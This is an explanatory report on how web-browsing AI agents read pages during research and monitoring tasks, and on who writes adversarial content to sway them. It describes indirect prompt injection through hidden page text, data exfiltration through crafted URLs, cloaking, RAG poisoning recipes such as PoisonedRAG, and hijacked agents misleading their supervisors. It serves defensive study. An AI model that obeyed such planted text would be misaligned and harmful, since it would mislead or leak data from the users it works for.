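# Web-browsing AI agents and adversarial content in research and monitoring tasks

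## How an AI agent browses, researches and monitors

A browsing agent is an AI system that chooses which web pages to search for, open and act on to complete a task. It is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Ordinary software carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a search, loading a page or pressing a button. In *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) distinguish such an agent from a plain chatbot by its loop. The agent observes the state of a page, reasons about the next step, executes it, observes the new state, and repeats this until the task is complete.

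People give these agents work that they used to do themselves in many browser tabs. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) lists some of the requests that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggests to users, such as comparing three couches by dimensions, material, delivery time and return policy, or checking several pricing pages against a company's requirements. TechRound, a British business site, lists tracking competitors' announcements as a use for sales departments. Such tasks lead agents to interested sources, whose authors gain or lose by what the reader concludes. Most of what these sources publish is ordinary salesmanship, but some is adversarial content, which someone writes or places to make a reader conclude or do something that serves the author against the reader's interest.

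The running example is an invented firm that sells standing desks online. Every morning at six, its agent reads the same 20 pages: product pages from eight rival shops, seven review sites and five forum threads. The agent reports what has changed since the day before and suggests prices for the firm's own desks. Nearly everyone who writes those pages has an interest in the outcome. The rivals want the sale, a review site may earn a commission on the desks it praises, and anyone with an account can post in the forum.

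### One run, from request to answer

Suppose that before setting up the morning watch, the firm asked its agent a single question: which rival desks under $700 carry a motor warranty of five years or more? The model receives the question along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of functions it may call. In the typical prompt that Mudryi and colleagues describe, these functions include navigate, extract_content, input_text and submit_input. The model cannot load a page itself, so it writes a function call in a fixed format, which the surrounding software parses and executes.

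The first call is usually a search. Microsoft's developer documentation describes a fast mode, where the model forwards the user's words to the search tool and answers from the top-ranked sources, and agentic search, where a reasoning model manages the search. In agentic search, the warranty question might become "standing desk motor warranty 5 years", then "best standing desk under 700", then a query for each brand found. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that these intermediate queries are stochastic, so nobody, including the user, knows them in advance.

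For each search result, a person would see a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short piece of text from the search engine. How much of this the model receives from its search tool depends on the product. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), a study of Anthropic's coding agent, found that the search step passed on only titles and addresses and discarded the date of the page's last update. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, built a similar test environment, but its search results keep a timestamp. Other agents receive the snippets too and can write an answer from them without opening a page. In either case, the model chooses which pages to read based on a line or two per result, including a title that the site's owner usually wrote.

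Next the agent opens pages. OpenAI documents three actions for its developer web search tool: search, open_page and find_in_page. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude models can fetch only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier search or fetch results. This stops the model from fetching addresses it made up, but the model can still follow links from pages it has already read, such as a link from a review site to a shop.

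After each page the model either searches again, opens something else or answers. Bi and colleagues write the whole run as a sequence

(q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, y)

where q is the user's question, each a is an action, each o is what the agent observes as a result, and y is the final answer. The notation brings out a dependence that is easy to overlook. The model chooses every action in the light of what stands to its left, so a page that the agent reads early can steer the searches that come later. A review blaming cheap single motors for early failures may send the desk agent off to look for dual-motor desks, which the firm never asked about.

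Runs may also end before a careful person would stop. Bi and colleagues allowed ten rounds of decisions, each of which could include several tool calls, and then forced a final answer. A run may end with an action instead of an answer. Rijo explains that OpenAI's Chrome extension pulls text from the user's open tabs in Chat mode, while in Work mode it clicks, types and submits inside those tabs, usually on sites where the user has already signed in.

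### The forms in which a page reaches the model

A person sees the rendered page, including its layout, pictures and details such as a crossed-out price. The model works from a conversion of that page, and each kind of conversion drops or adds something.

A search snippet gives an agent the least information about a page. Search engines draw it from their own stored copy of the page, so it can be out of date. It can also cut a sentence off before its qualification. A snippet for a competitor's page might show a price of $549 when the live page has gone up to $599. Engineering Playbook's *WebFetch and WebSearch* warns of stale snippets and advises opening the page before quoting it, though the guide is anonymous and therefore weak evidence.

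Extracted text is fuller. Software downloads the page, strips out the markup and styling, and passes on the words. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the service retrieves the full text and converts PDF files automatically, but it does not support pages that JavaScript builds in the browser after loading. Many shops load their prices this way, so the desk agent could receive a complete product description without the price. The Engineering Playbook adds that a page behind a login comes back oddly short, and that a long page may arrive with its middle replaced by a marker.

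The stripping can also be uneven. In *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a small independent test, Claude fetched pages and described what it had received. It reported no styling code, but estimated that navigation text made up roughly the first 60 to 65 per cent of the characters on one short page. That figure deserves some caution because it is the model's own estimate. Losing the styling matters because a crossed-out $799 beside a current $599 may reach the model as two bare numbers, and words that the styling hides from human visitors can survive the extraction and look like any other words.

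A third form is the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements that a browser builds from the page's code and that scripts continue to change. Mudryi and colleagues surveyed agents in May 2025 and found that using the DOM was the most common way to extract a page. The DOM includes content that scripts have loaded, such as a price, as well as collapsed menus, image descriptions, and elements that never appear on the screen.

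Browsers derive a smaller tree, called the accessibility tree, from the DOM for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. It lists each link, button and heading with its role and name, which suits an agent that needs to know what it can click. But a page's author can set those names separately from the visible text, so a button that reads "Compare" on the screen may have a different name in the tree.

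A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees. It leaves out invisible text and lets the model read words that appear only in images. But it captures only the part of the page on display, small print may blur, and a cookie notice can cover the price. Many agents therefore combine screenshots with other representations of the page. WebVoyager, a research system that Mudryi and colleagues describe, used both screenshots and DOM information. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists permissions for reading a page's text and taking screenshots, and mentions access to DOM state for developers who are debugging. An agent with two views of a page could in principle notice that they disagree, provided something prompts it to compare them.

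### One input for the request and the page

Whatever its form, the page becomes part of the same input as the user's request. At each step, a language model works only from this input, called its context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's words, the record of earlier steps and the material returned by tools. Anthropic publishes a sample exchange in which the full text of a fetched article appears as a block in the conversation, along with its address. OpenAI says that page text, screenshots, tool calls and summaries can all become part of the context of Codex, its coding agent.

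The block has a label marking it as the result of a fetch, and developers train models to take account of such labels, but the label is part of the same input. Conventional software can keep commands and data in separate channels, so that a customer's surname never runs as a command. A language model has no equivalent partition. It processes the firm's instruction to "give prices in dollars" and a rival page's instruction to "describe our desk as the cheapest" by the same mechanism, and it has to work out from position, labelling and meaning which to follow. Text like the rival's, which its author wants the agent to obey but which did not come from the user, is called indirect prompt injection.

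A page can affect an agent's answer without containing an instruction. If a forum post falsely claims that a certain motor burns out within two years, the claim enters the agent's context alongside the true reports and influences the answer as they do. The claim can also outlast the page if the agent saves it. Zhang and colleagues describe three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, that keep interim findings, sources and past searches in their own store and write the final report from it.

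### Research tasks and monitoring tasks

The warranty question is a research task, in which the agent answers a one-off question from pages it finds and produces a report or recommendation. The most elaborate version is deep research. Zhang and colleagues describe a deep research system as one that breaks the question into parts, issues many searches, compares sources and writes a structured report with citations. OpenAI advertises that its own product uses hundreds of online sources. A long list of sources may offer less protection than it appears to, because Zhang and colleagues found that for many topics the searches keep returning the same few pages.

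The morning watch is a monitoring task, in which the agent checks the same pages or questions on a schedule and reports or acts when something changes. To detect changes, it needs a baseline, an earlier state to compare with what it reads now. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes monitoring tasks as checks that notify the user of a relevant update, can draw on previous runs, and stop once a defined end condition is met. Recurring tasks can run as often as once an hour on paid plans and once a day on free accounts. An agent that checks 20 pages once a day makes 7,300 page readings a year.

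Repetition also changes the task. Search Engine Journal's *When A Search Query Becomes A Standing Instruction* (2026) observes that a later update may include information that did not exist when the user made the request. The desk firm writes its instructions once, but the agent reads the 20 pages again every morning, and anyone who can edit those pages may keep changing them. Anything the agent remembers from earlier runs adds another problem.

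Users also attend to the two kinds of task differently. Someone who has just asked a research question is waiting for the answer and will probably read it. A monitoring task may run without posting any update, as OpenAI notes when discussing usage charges. If the desk agent misses a rival's price cut, the firm may hear nothing that morning, just as it would if the price had not changed.

### The products in late 2026

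Stand-alone agentic browsers, which are built around an AI agent, have done poorly over the past year. OpenAI launched one called Atlas in October 2025, and it stopped working on 9 August 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. A month before the shutdown, Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) reported that Comet, a rival browser from the search company Perplexity, was losing momentum and that Dia, another competitor, had turned to business customers.

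The function has survived by moving into the browsers people already use. OpenAI's Chrome extension gained control over tabs on 15 October 2026 and has more than 7 million users, according to the Chrome Web Store count cited in SMARTmania's *ChatGPT nyní umí nahlížet do záložek v prohlížeči* (2026). Google has given its Gemini assistant in Chrome a comparable feature, auto browse, and Anthropic offers its Claude extension to paying subscribers. OpenAI also runs a cloud browser on its own servers and has another browser in its desktop app. The choice of browser affects what the agent sees. According to OpenAI, the desktop app's browser keeps its own state, whereas the extension works in the user's Chrome profile with its signed-in sessions. If a shop shows members a lower price, the desk firm's agent could therefore see different prices in the two browsers.

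Deep-research tools are another group, and the best-known commercial ones are OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research. Outsiders can only partly test the commercial tools. Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks on the open systems because they could not intercept the pages that the companies' servers retrieve, and a full test would have required putting false content on the live web.

Scheduled agents have spread fastest recently. OpenAI introduced its Work mode in July in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), and suggested using it to check websites and dashboards each morning and report what had changed, which is almost the same as the desk firm's assignment. Anthropic's extension accepts daily, weekly, monthly and annual tasks. On 28 September, Google opened monitoring in AI Mode, its conversational search, to all users. It covers websites, forums, social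 posts and a catalogue of more than 60 billion products, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally*. A day later, OpenAI released "dots", always-on agents with their own cloud computer and browser.

These services differ in how much control the user has over the source list. The desk firm chose its 20 addresses itself. Someone who asks Google to watch the market for standing desks lets Google choose the sources. Search Engine Journal found that none of the Google announcements it reviewed explained how Search selects the sources for an update.

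## How live web pages differ from data the reader controls

The desk firm's agent reads more than the 20 web pages. To suggest a price, it checks the firm's stock database for the number of desks in the warehouse, and it can go back to the reports it filed on earlier mornings. Whether the reader or somebody else wrote a text is separate from whether the text can still change, so calling these records static and a rival's page live would misdescribe the difference. The stock database changes with every sale, while a copy of the rival's page that the firm saved in June will never change.

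| | Frozen | Can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The firm wrote it | Its archived reports | Its stock database |
| Someone else wrote it | A saved copy of a rival's page | The rival's page today |

Researchers tend to conflate whether a data source changes with whether outsiders can write to it. Zhang and colleagues contrast deep-research agents with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software picks passages from a document store and puts them into the model's context along with the question. They describe the store as typically static and closed. That fits common practice, but a store can have one property without the other. A company wiki that only employees can edit may change all day, and last year's copy of Wikipedia is static although strangers wrote it.

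### Six differences

The firm decides which employees can change its own records, such as stock figures. It has no say over who edits the rival's page, and anyone who registers can post in a forum thread. The person publishing at a web address can also change without notice. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that domain names are leased, and that anyone can buy one once the lease lapses. They studied image collections that researchers distribute as lists of web addresses, and calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two popular collections. If one of the desk firm's seven review sites closed, a desk maker could buy its address and publish under a name the agent already relies on.

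The firm also chooses which text comes back from its database by writing the query. On the web, the agent, the search engine and the site all affect which text arrives. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes pages outside the victim's system and competes for a place in the search results. The experiments assume the pages win a place, whereas Zhang and colleagues stress that a search may not return a page, however well it fits the question. Sites can also limit how much an agent reads. When Chen and colleagues collected ordinary search results for their tests, about 30 per cent provided only snippet-level text because of paywalls and limits on automated reading. Promoters have good reason to leave their pages open, so an agent may end up weighing a full advertisement against a snippet of a careful product test.

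Unlike an archived report, a web page may change or disappear by next year. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* sampled just under a million pages from 2013 to 2023 and found that a quarter of them were gone by October 2023. About one in five of the pages from 2021 had vanished within two years. Pew did not count pages that still existed but had changed, which matter more to someone watching prices. Carlini and colleagues found that by August 2022, nine months after the release of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million images, about 183 million of the images no longer closely matched the originals. They inspected a few thousand of the domains involved and found none that looked malicious. Images are not product pages, but the result suggests that most change on the web is innocent, so a changed page is weak evidence of manipulation. Change still makes it harder to repeat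 a reading, which is why *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test for deep-research agents, replaced live search with a fixed collection of documents.

Two employees with the same access who look up a desk in the stock database see the same number, but two visitors to the rival's page may see different ones because the server builds a response to each request. *A Whole New World* (2025) lists some of what a site can learn about a visitor, including the preferred language, browser, operating system and installed fonts. Shops have honest uses for this, such as showing prices in euros, but a site can also practise cloaking, which here means serving AI agents a version that people never see. In either case, if the firm's owner doubts a figure in the morning report and opens the page on her phone, she may not see the text that the agent read.

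Whoever writes a live page can also tailor it to particular readers if the site can recognise them. For *FP-Agent*, Wang and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded how seven browsing agents and a group of people booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from one another, while the browser's technical traits helped only a little because several agents shared them. The study's detector caught all seven agents, and Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one. A rival that built its own detector might therefore recognise an agent that a standard service misses. The experiment tested only recognition, not whether a site could then deceive the agent. A site may not need a detector to recognise the desk agent, since a visitor that reads the same page at six every morning stands out in a server log.

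The remaining difference is that reading a web page sends information out. Nobody outside the firm learns that the agent opened an archived report, but to load a web page the agent must request a particular URL from the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this. Text on a page gets the model to request a URL with private data attached to the end, such as the user's email address, and the attacker reads the data in the site's log. The request may be for an embedded image that loads in the background, so the user notices nothing. OpenAI's agents therefore load a URL automatically only if an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact URL in public. Otherwise, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI adds that this safeguard does not make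 a page's content trustworthy. Search queries can also reveal private information. A search for "standing desk supplier under $310" tells an outsider roughly what the desk firm pays. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, a check for outgoing data also covers searches in Deep Research.

Reading a live page can even change data on the server. In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that loaded links in advance to speed up browsing. The programmer Simon Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, relayed reports that it was doing this inside password-protected applications, where loading a "delete this" link could have the same effect as clicking it. The program bypassed the warning prompts that developers had added. Web standards distinguish requests that only read data from requests that change it. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page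 for web developers, calls read requests "safe" because the visitor asks for no change, but notes that the server may still alter its state, for example by keeping a log. In the discussion under Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), an alert for web designers, one commenter argued that applications that deleted things on a read request were themselves at fault. Even so, an agent signed in to a supplier's site built this way can cancel an order by opening the wrong link.

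### The argument for trusting the firm's own archive

Given all this, one might conclude that static, self-controlled data are safe to act on. Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Only people the firm trusts can write to its store.
2. People the firm trusts write what is true.
3. A frozen text stays as they wrote it.
4. What was true when they wrote it is still true when the agent acts.
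5. Therefore the agent can safely act on a frozen text from the firm's store.

The conclusion follows well enough if the premises hold. The most instructive premise is that only trusted people can write to the store, and a line of security research studies cases where this is false.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, began it by planting false passages in document stores. A RAG system has a component called a retriever, which turns the question Q and each stored passage T into lists of numbers and scores how alike they are:

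score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g are the programs that produce the numbers, and Sim is a measure of similarity. Only the k passages with the highest scores go to the model. A planted passage therefore has to score high enough to be among those k, and once there it has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. These two aims can conflict, because a passage that merely repeated the question would score very high and answer nothing. Zou and colleagues solved this by building each passage from two parts,

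P = S ⊕ I

where I is the false claim, S is text written to attract the retriever, and ⊕ means that one follows the other. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself as S. With five such passages per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the target questions. The size of the store offered little protection because the model never sees most of it.

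*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) showed that this method works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the passages retrieved. Later attacks need only a single document. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote each document as a news update, conceding the old answer, inventing events that overturned it and naming several authorities that supposedly agreed with the new one. For the desk firm, it might be a memo saying that a motor once carried a five-year warranty but that, after a series of failures, three testing bodies now list it at two years. The attack succeeded on 61 to 91 per cent of questions, depending on the question set and the model. But these experiments used far smaller stores, with 115 to 9,139 genuine passages, and success rates were lowest in the largest store. The question sets also differed, so size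 may not be the reason, but the results are weak evidence of how one false document would fare among millions.

All these experiments start with the attacker's text already in the store. Zou and colleagues suggest it could get there through a Wikipedia edit, through fake news or a hostile website if the store draws on the internet, or through an insider if the store is private. Lu and colleagues treat this question as out of scope. *InceptionRAG* (2026) defends the assumption as practical for open-domain systems, which often take in unverified sources, while Zhang and colleagues call it "often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores". Both seem to be right, since they are describing different stores. The experiments support only the claim that, if a suitable false passage gets in, the model will often repeat it.

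Whether adversarial content can get into a store depends on who can write to it. Only warehouse staff write to the desk firm's stock database, so its writers can be trusted, barring a dishonest employee or a break-in. That assumption is less certain for a general document store. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports among the private sources that the owner does not fully control. The software that searches the store may not help either. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that a retrieval library such as the widely used FAISS does not track who owns a document or who may add one, and leaves that to the surrounding system.

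The firm's archived reports are a subtler case. The agent wrote them all, but it drew on pages written by rivals, reviewers and forum users. If the report of 3 March repeats a false claim about a motor, an agent that consults the archive in October may assume the firm has established the claim, because it appears under the firm's own name.

Trusted people also make mistakes. If a warehouse clerk accidentally types 410 desks instead of 41, the agent may suggest a discount to clear desks that do not exist. Such an error can harm the firm even though no adversary was involved.

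A frozen text stays as its author left it, including any false statements. Carlini and colleagues describe a case in which the frozen version is worse than the live one. Anyone can vandalise a Wikipedia article, but other editors usually undo the damage within minutes. Many datasets, however, draw on complete copies of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produced twice a month at the time of the study, working through the articles in a predictable order. If software copies an article at time t and editors need a time Δ to notice a bad edit, then a bad edit made between t − Δ and t goes into the copy. Editors soon correct the live article, but the false sentence stays in the copy. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict the moment of copying to within minutes, but did not carry out the attack. They recommended copying the articles in random order, or waiting long enough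 for editors to catch bad edits first.

Frozen data can also go out of date. A report from last Tuesday that gives the rival's price as $549 was correct when the agent filed it, but it becomes misleading as soon as the price goes up. The firm's stock database is useful because it changes. People therefore find "static, self-controlled data" reassuring almost entirely because they know who wrote it, rather than because it is static.

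### Four hard cases

The desk firm's own website carries customer reviews. The firm owns the server and can delete anything on it, but a rival's employee can pose as a customer and post a review. *TriShieldRAG* counts anyone who can upload a document to such a collection as an attacker, even without inside access. A single page can therefore belong in two rows of the table, because the firm wrote the price and a stranger wrote the review. Being able to delete the review helps, and the firm can't do that on the rival's page, but deletion doesn't change what the agent read before anyone noticed the review.

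An internal document store that the firm fills from the web is less private than it looks. In the attack that *Confundo* (2026) describes, the attacker never accesses the store and knows nothing about how it works, but simply prepares a document and waits for the victim's software to copy it. The text can then appear beside the firm's own memos in the same search, and the model can't reliably tell them apart unless somebody recorded where each passage came from. *Confundo* also proposes that website owners use the technique to protect their content from unauthorised copying, so a firm that scrapes pages without permission could collect false text meant as a defence.

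Someone else also writes a paid data feed, but the seller has better reasons to be accurate. If the desk firm buys a daily file of competitors' prices, the seller loses customers when the numbers are wrong, and the contract may give the firm some recourse. But the seller has to get the prices from somewhere, and if it scrapes the rivals' pages, their claims still reach the firm. If the feed contains only web addresses, the firm has to download the text itself, perhaps after the page has changed. Carlini and colleagues found this weakness in the image collections. Their remedy was a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that comes out different if the file has changed. Six of the ten datasets in their study adopted it. A matching hash proves that the firm received the file the seller checked, but not that the prices in it are right.

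Finally, suppose the firm saves a copy of a rival's page that contains a hidden instruction for AI agents to describe the rival's desk as the cheapest. The rival can no longer edit the copy or tailor it to a particular visitor. But the instruction is still in the copy, and if the firm's software extracts hidden text, the model receives it every time the agent opens the file. If the copy still loads its pictures from the rival's server, opening it in a browser also sends a request there, as with the embedded images that OpenAI describes. To avoid that, the firm would have to save the pictures as well or keep only the text.

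### A difference of kind or of degree

Chen and colleagues argue that moving from a document store to the open web changes both the threat and how attacks work, since an attacker can then manipulate authority cues, snippets and apparent agreement between search results. Bi and colleagues also clearly distinguish the two settings, arguing that studies of poisoned stores generally assume a predefined collection, while an agent on the open web has to decide what to search for, which pages to inspect and whether to look again when sources conflict.

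Authorship doesn't clearly separate controlled data from live web pages in every case. Company wikis, shop pages with reviews, and data stores filled by scraping the web monthly or hourly all fall between the stock database and the rival's page today. Each step along this range lets in more outsiders or leaves less time to catch what they wrote, so any cutoff for controlled data would be arbitrary. Some of the manipulations that Chen and colleagues list can also occur inside a data store. The false documents in *ToxicRAG*, for example, rely on invented authorities and apparent agreement.

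Opening a live page puts the agent in contact with the page's author, which seems to be a difference in kind. The rival's server receives a request and can choose its reply based on who sent it. This lets the rival send readers different texts, adapt to a particular agent and collect data from its requests. When the agent opens a text file on the firm's own disk, the author doesn't find out and can't change the text, however hostile it is. Even if a store scrapes the page every hour, the rival sees only the scraper's requests, not the questions the firm later puts to the store. A false claim about a motor doesn't depend on contact with the author, and can mislead the agent as easily from the firm's own disk as from the rival's server.

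## Who writes content to influence agents, and what they gain

Several kinds of people could profit from writing the false claim about the motor. A company whose desks use a different motor would gain if the agent left the affected models out of its report. So would a review site that earns more from that company's desks. In security research, a threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. In the threat model for an agent that reads shop pages, reviews and forums, six kinds of author matter most.

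| Author | What they can write | What they may know about the agent | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Its own shop pages and product data | What shoppers ask, and what public chatbots answer | A recommendation |
| Rival of that seller | Its own pages, and forum posts or reviews about other people's products | The same | The omission of a competing product |
| Marketing agency | Articles, rankings and reviews on many sites at once | The results of repeated tests on several chatbots | A fee from the seller |
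| Affiliate site | Reviews and comparison pages | Which of its pages AI systems cite | A commission on each sale |
| Fraudster | Entire fake shops | That some agents can pay or hold private data | A payment, or the data |
| Watched company | The page that the agent reads every morning | When the agent visits, and how its owner reacts | A false market signal |

These authors cannot edit the model, the developer's instructions or the firm's request, but they only need somewhere to publish text that the agent may read. They cannot know an agent's exact search queries in advance, but they can write for a whole topic, such as motor failures. Because popular chatbots are open to everyone, an agency can ask one the same question fifty times, change its own articles and ask again.

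The watched company is in the best position to learn about a particular agent. It can see the six o'clock visits in its server log and look up the desk firm's public prices. If it raises a price three times and the firm follows a day later each time, the company can make a good guess at the firm's pricing rule. It could then list a desk at $599 while giving every shopper who reaches the checkout a $50 coupon. The agent would record $599, the firm might raise its own price, and the company would go on selling at $549.

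One company can also have several of these roles. Each of the eight rival shops is a seller, a rival and a watched company. Any of them may also hire an agency whose articles never mention the client, so a page's address is a poor guide to who paid for it.

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts the methods for influencing agents into six classes by what each one targets. Content injection traps target the agent's perception by placing commands where software reads them but people do not see them. Semantic manipulation traps target its reasoning, for example through loaded or authoritative wording that contains no command. Cognitive state traps corrupt what the agent remembers, looks up or learns. Behavioural control traps are explicit commands that make the agent act for the attacker, for example by sending out private data. Systemic traps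 exploit the tendency of similar agents to react alike, for example by all rushing to buy the same scarce item. Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to mislead the person supervising it. The classes overlap, and the paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than the others. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin wrote on X that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks.

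### Where salesmanship becomes adversarial

Content is adversarial if it meets three conditions.

1. The author writes or places the content in order to bring about a conclusion or an action.
2. The author gains from that conclusion or action.
3. The conclusion or action goes against the reader's interest.

The condition about the reader's interest decides most cases, and it is also the vaguest. The desk firm wants its agent to reach conclusions that the evidence supports, and to follow the firm's instructions rather than a stranger's. Content goes against that interest if it works by giving the agent a false picture of the evidence or by replacing the firm's instructions. As a practical test, content is not adversarial if it would work just as well on a reader who knows who wrote it, what the author stands to gain and what the author left out.

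Here are seven pieces of content about standing desks, roughly in order from harmless to hostile.

1. An accurate specification sheet gives a desk's height range, maximum load and warranty.
2. Sales talk on the shop page calls it "the most comfortable desk you will ever own".
3. The maker moves the warranty term out of a picture and into plain text, so that AI systems can find and quote it. This is honest generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing or placing content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it.
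4. A comparison page by the maker ranks its own desk above four others on criteria that the maker picked, and says nothing about how long the motors last.
5. Fifty customers receive $20 each for a five-star review and do not mention the money.
6. A seller invents a desk, along with the experts and customers who praise it.
7. Text that is invisible to people tells AI agents to rank the maker's desk first.

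The specification sheet and the honest GEO pass the test easily, because the warranty is five years no matter who wrote the page. Sales talk usually passes too, since readers expect a seller to praise its own desk. But Franklin and colleagues count it as a trap when someone fills a page with superlatives to skew a model's summary. They cite evidence that language models, like people, respond to how facts are framed. Sales talk can therefore be adversarial even if every sentence is true, when its effect depends on the model failing to discount it.

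The comparison page is the hardest to judge. On the maker's own website, under its logo, a careful reader expects the maker's product to win, although the page may still mislead by not mentioning motors. On a site that looks independent, the same page fails the test because much of its influence depends on readers not knowing who wrote it. The paid reviews, the invented desk and the hidden command clearly fail.

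Simpler criteria sort these cases less well. Counting all content intended to influence the reader would include all seven, since even the specification sheet is there to sell desks. Counting only content intended to mislead works better, but is hard to do from the text alone. A forum user who sincerely blames the motor for a fault in her wiring may write the same sentence as a rival's employee. Both posts mislead the agent equally, though only the employee's is adversarial. The difference matters for blame and for what happens next, because the employee has a reason to reword the post and repost it if a moderator deletes it.

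Deception is a better criterion because it covers the paid reviews and the invented desk but not the specification sheet. But a visible line asking AI assistants to recommend the maker's desk deceives nobody and asserts nothing false, and it may still take control of the agent. Deception by omission also comes in degrees, as the comparison page shows.

Harm is the least useful of the three criteria because it depends on the outcome. The paid reviews may happen to praise the best desk, and an accurate specification sheet may lead someone to buy a desk that doesn't suit her. Failed attempts harm no one, so a count based on harm would leave out most of what researchers have found on the web.

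People can use prompt injection for purposes that don't harm the reader. Google, for example, found that some website authors had planted hidden instructions for AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries, which it considered benign.

The definition is broader than Franklin and colleagues' definition of an agent trap, which covers only content engineered specifically to misdirect or exploit an AI agent. Fake reviews written for human shoppers fall outside their definition, though they may mislead an agent just as badly.

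Consumer law on reviews targets deception, so it generally restricts paid reviews more than comparison pages. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans reviews by people who do not exist or who never used the product, including AI-generated ones. It also bans businesses from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or that they are negative. The rule covers one kind of comparison page, because a company may not present a review site it controls as independent. British law has banned fake reviews, and paid reviews that conceal the payment, since April 2025.

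Legislators and regulators wrote these rules with human readers in mind, and a hidden command to an AI agent is not a review. Broader laws against deceptive trading or computer misuse might cover it, depending on the country and what the command does. Responsibility for the result is also unsettled. According to The Decoder, the Google DeepMind researchers point to an "accountability gap" when a hijacked agent commits a financial crime, because the agent's operator, the model provider and the website's owner might each be liable.

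### Influence as a service

A seller who wants to influence AI systems does not need technical skill, because other companies sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) as a service. GEO grew out of search engine optimisation (SEO), which helps pages rank well in search results, and some businesses offer both. Much of their work is legitimate, but the term "GEO" is also used for manipulation. Bi and colleagues use "GEO" for the general practice and "GEO poisoning" for the manipulative kind, but China Media Project (2026) describes GEO itself as flooding the internet with fake information until chatbots treat it as true. A headline about a boom in GEO may therefore refer to better product pages or to large-scale deception.

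Some suppliers specialise in the deceptive part of the trade. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* reports that the boom in China has produced many companies and platforms that publish articles in bulk so that AI models will cite them. Google found an intricate promotional instruction, among other planted instructions, that seemed to come from an automated SEO suite. Agencies and toolmakers also change who bears the risk. An agency collects its fee if the client's name appears in chatbot answers, whether or not anyone buys the product, and the client may never see what the agency published.

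### What a recommendation is worth

For an author who wants sales, the monthly payoff is

payoff = queries × chance of being recommended × purchase rate × margin − cost

Suppose that people put 10,000 questions a month to AI systems about standing desks under $700. An affiliate site's misleading articles get one desk recommended in 30 per cent of the answers. One per cent of the people who see the recommendation buy the desk through the site's link, and the site earns $20 on each sale. All of these numbers are invented. Before costs, the site makes

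10,000 × 0.3 × 0.01 × $20 = $600 a month

A manufacturer that makes $150 on each desk would earn $4,500 from the same 30 sales, so it could pay an agency for work that an affiliate couldn't afford.

The formula overstates the author's gain because it counts every recommendation, including those that the desk would have received without the articles. If AI systems already recommended the desk in 25 per cent of answers, the articles added only five percentage points, which is worth $100 a month to the affiliate site. An unknown product starts from zero and has more room to gain, so sellers of obscure or nonexistent products have a stronger reason to try this than established brands do.

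The chance that an agent recommends a product is the chance that it comes across the content (exposure) multiplied by the chance that it then presents the product favourably in its final answer (endorsement). Bi and colleagues measure the two separately, and count even a lukewarm phrase such as "worth considering" as an endorsement. In the example, the 0.3 might come from a 50 per cent chance of exposure and a 60 per cent chance of endorsement after exposure. An author can try to increase exposure by publishing more pages, and endorsement by making the pages more convincing.

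People who write this content pay for the writing and for software or an agency, and they risk getting caught. Language models have made the writing cheap, and one set of articles can serve thousands of different questions for months. The risk varies more, because a manufacturer with a registered name can face fines and lose customers, while a fraudster can abandon one web address and buy another. Adding a line of hidden text to a page they already own costs almost nothing. Even if it worked in only 1 per cent of answers, it would bring the affiliate site $20 a month, so a low success rate is no reason to expect people to stop trying.

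A manufacturer that smears a rival may gain only some of the sales the rival loses. Suppose eight manufacturers share a market equally, and one posts a false claim that makes another lose 40 sales a month. If those buyers spread evenly over the remaining seven, the one that posted the claim gains about six sales and the other six get the rest. Smearing a rival is therefore most profitable in a market with only two or three sellers, or when the attacker's product is the obvious substitute.

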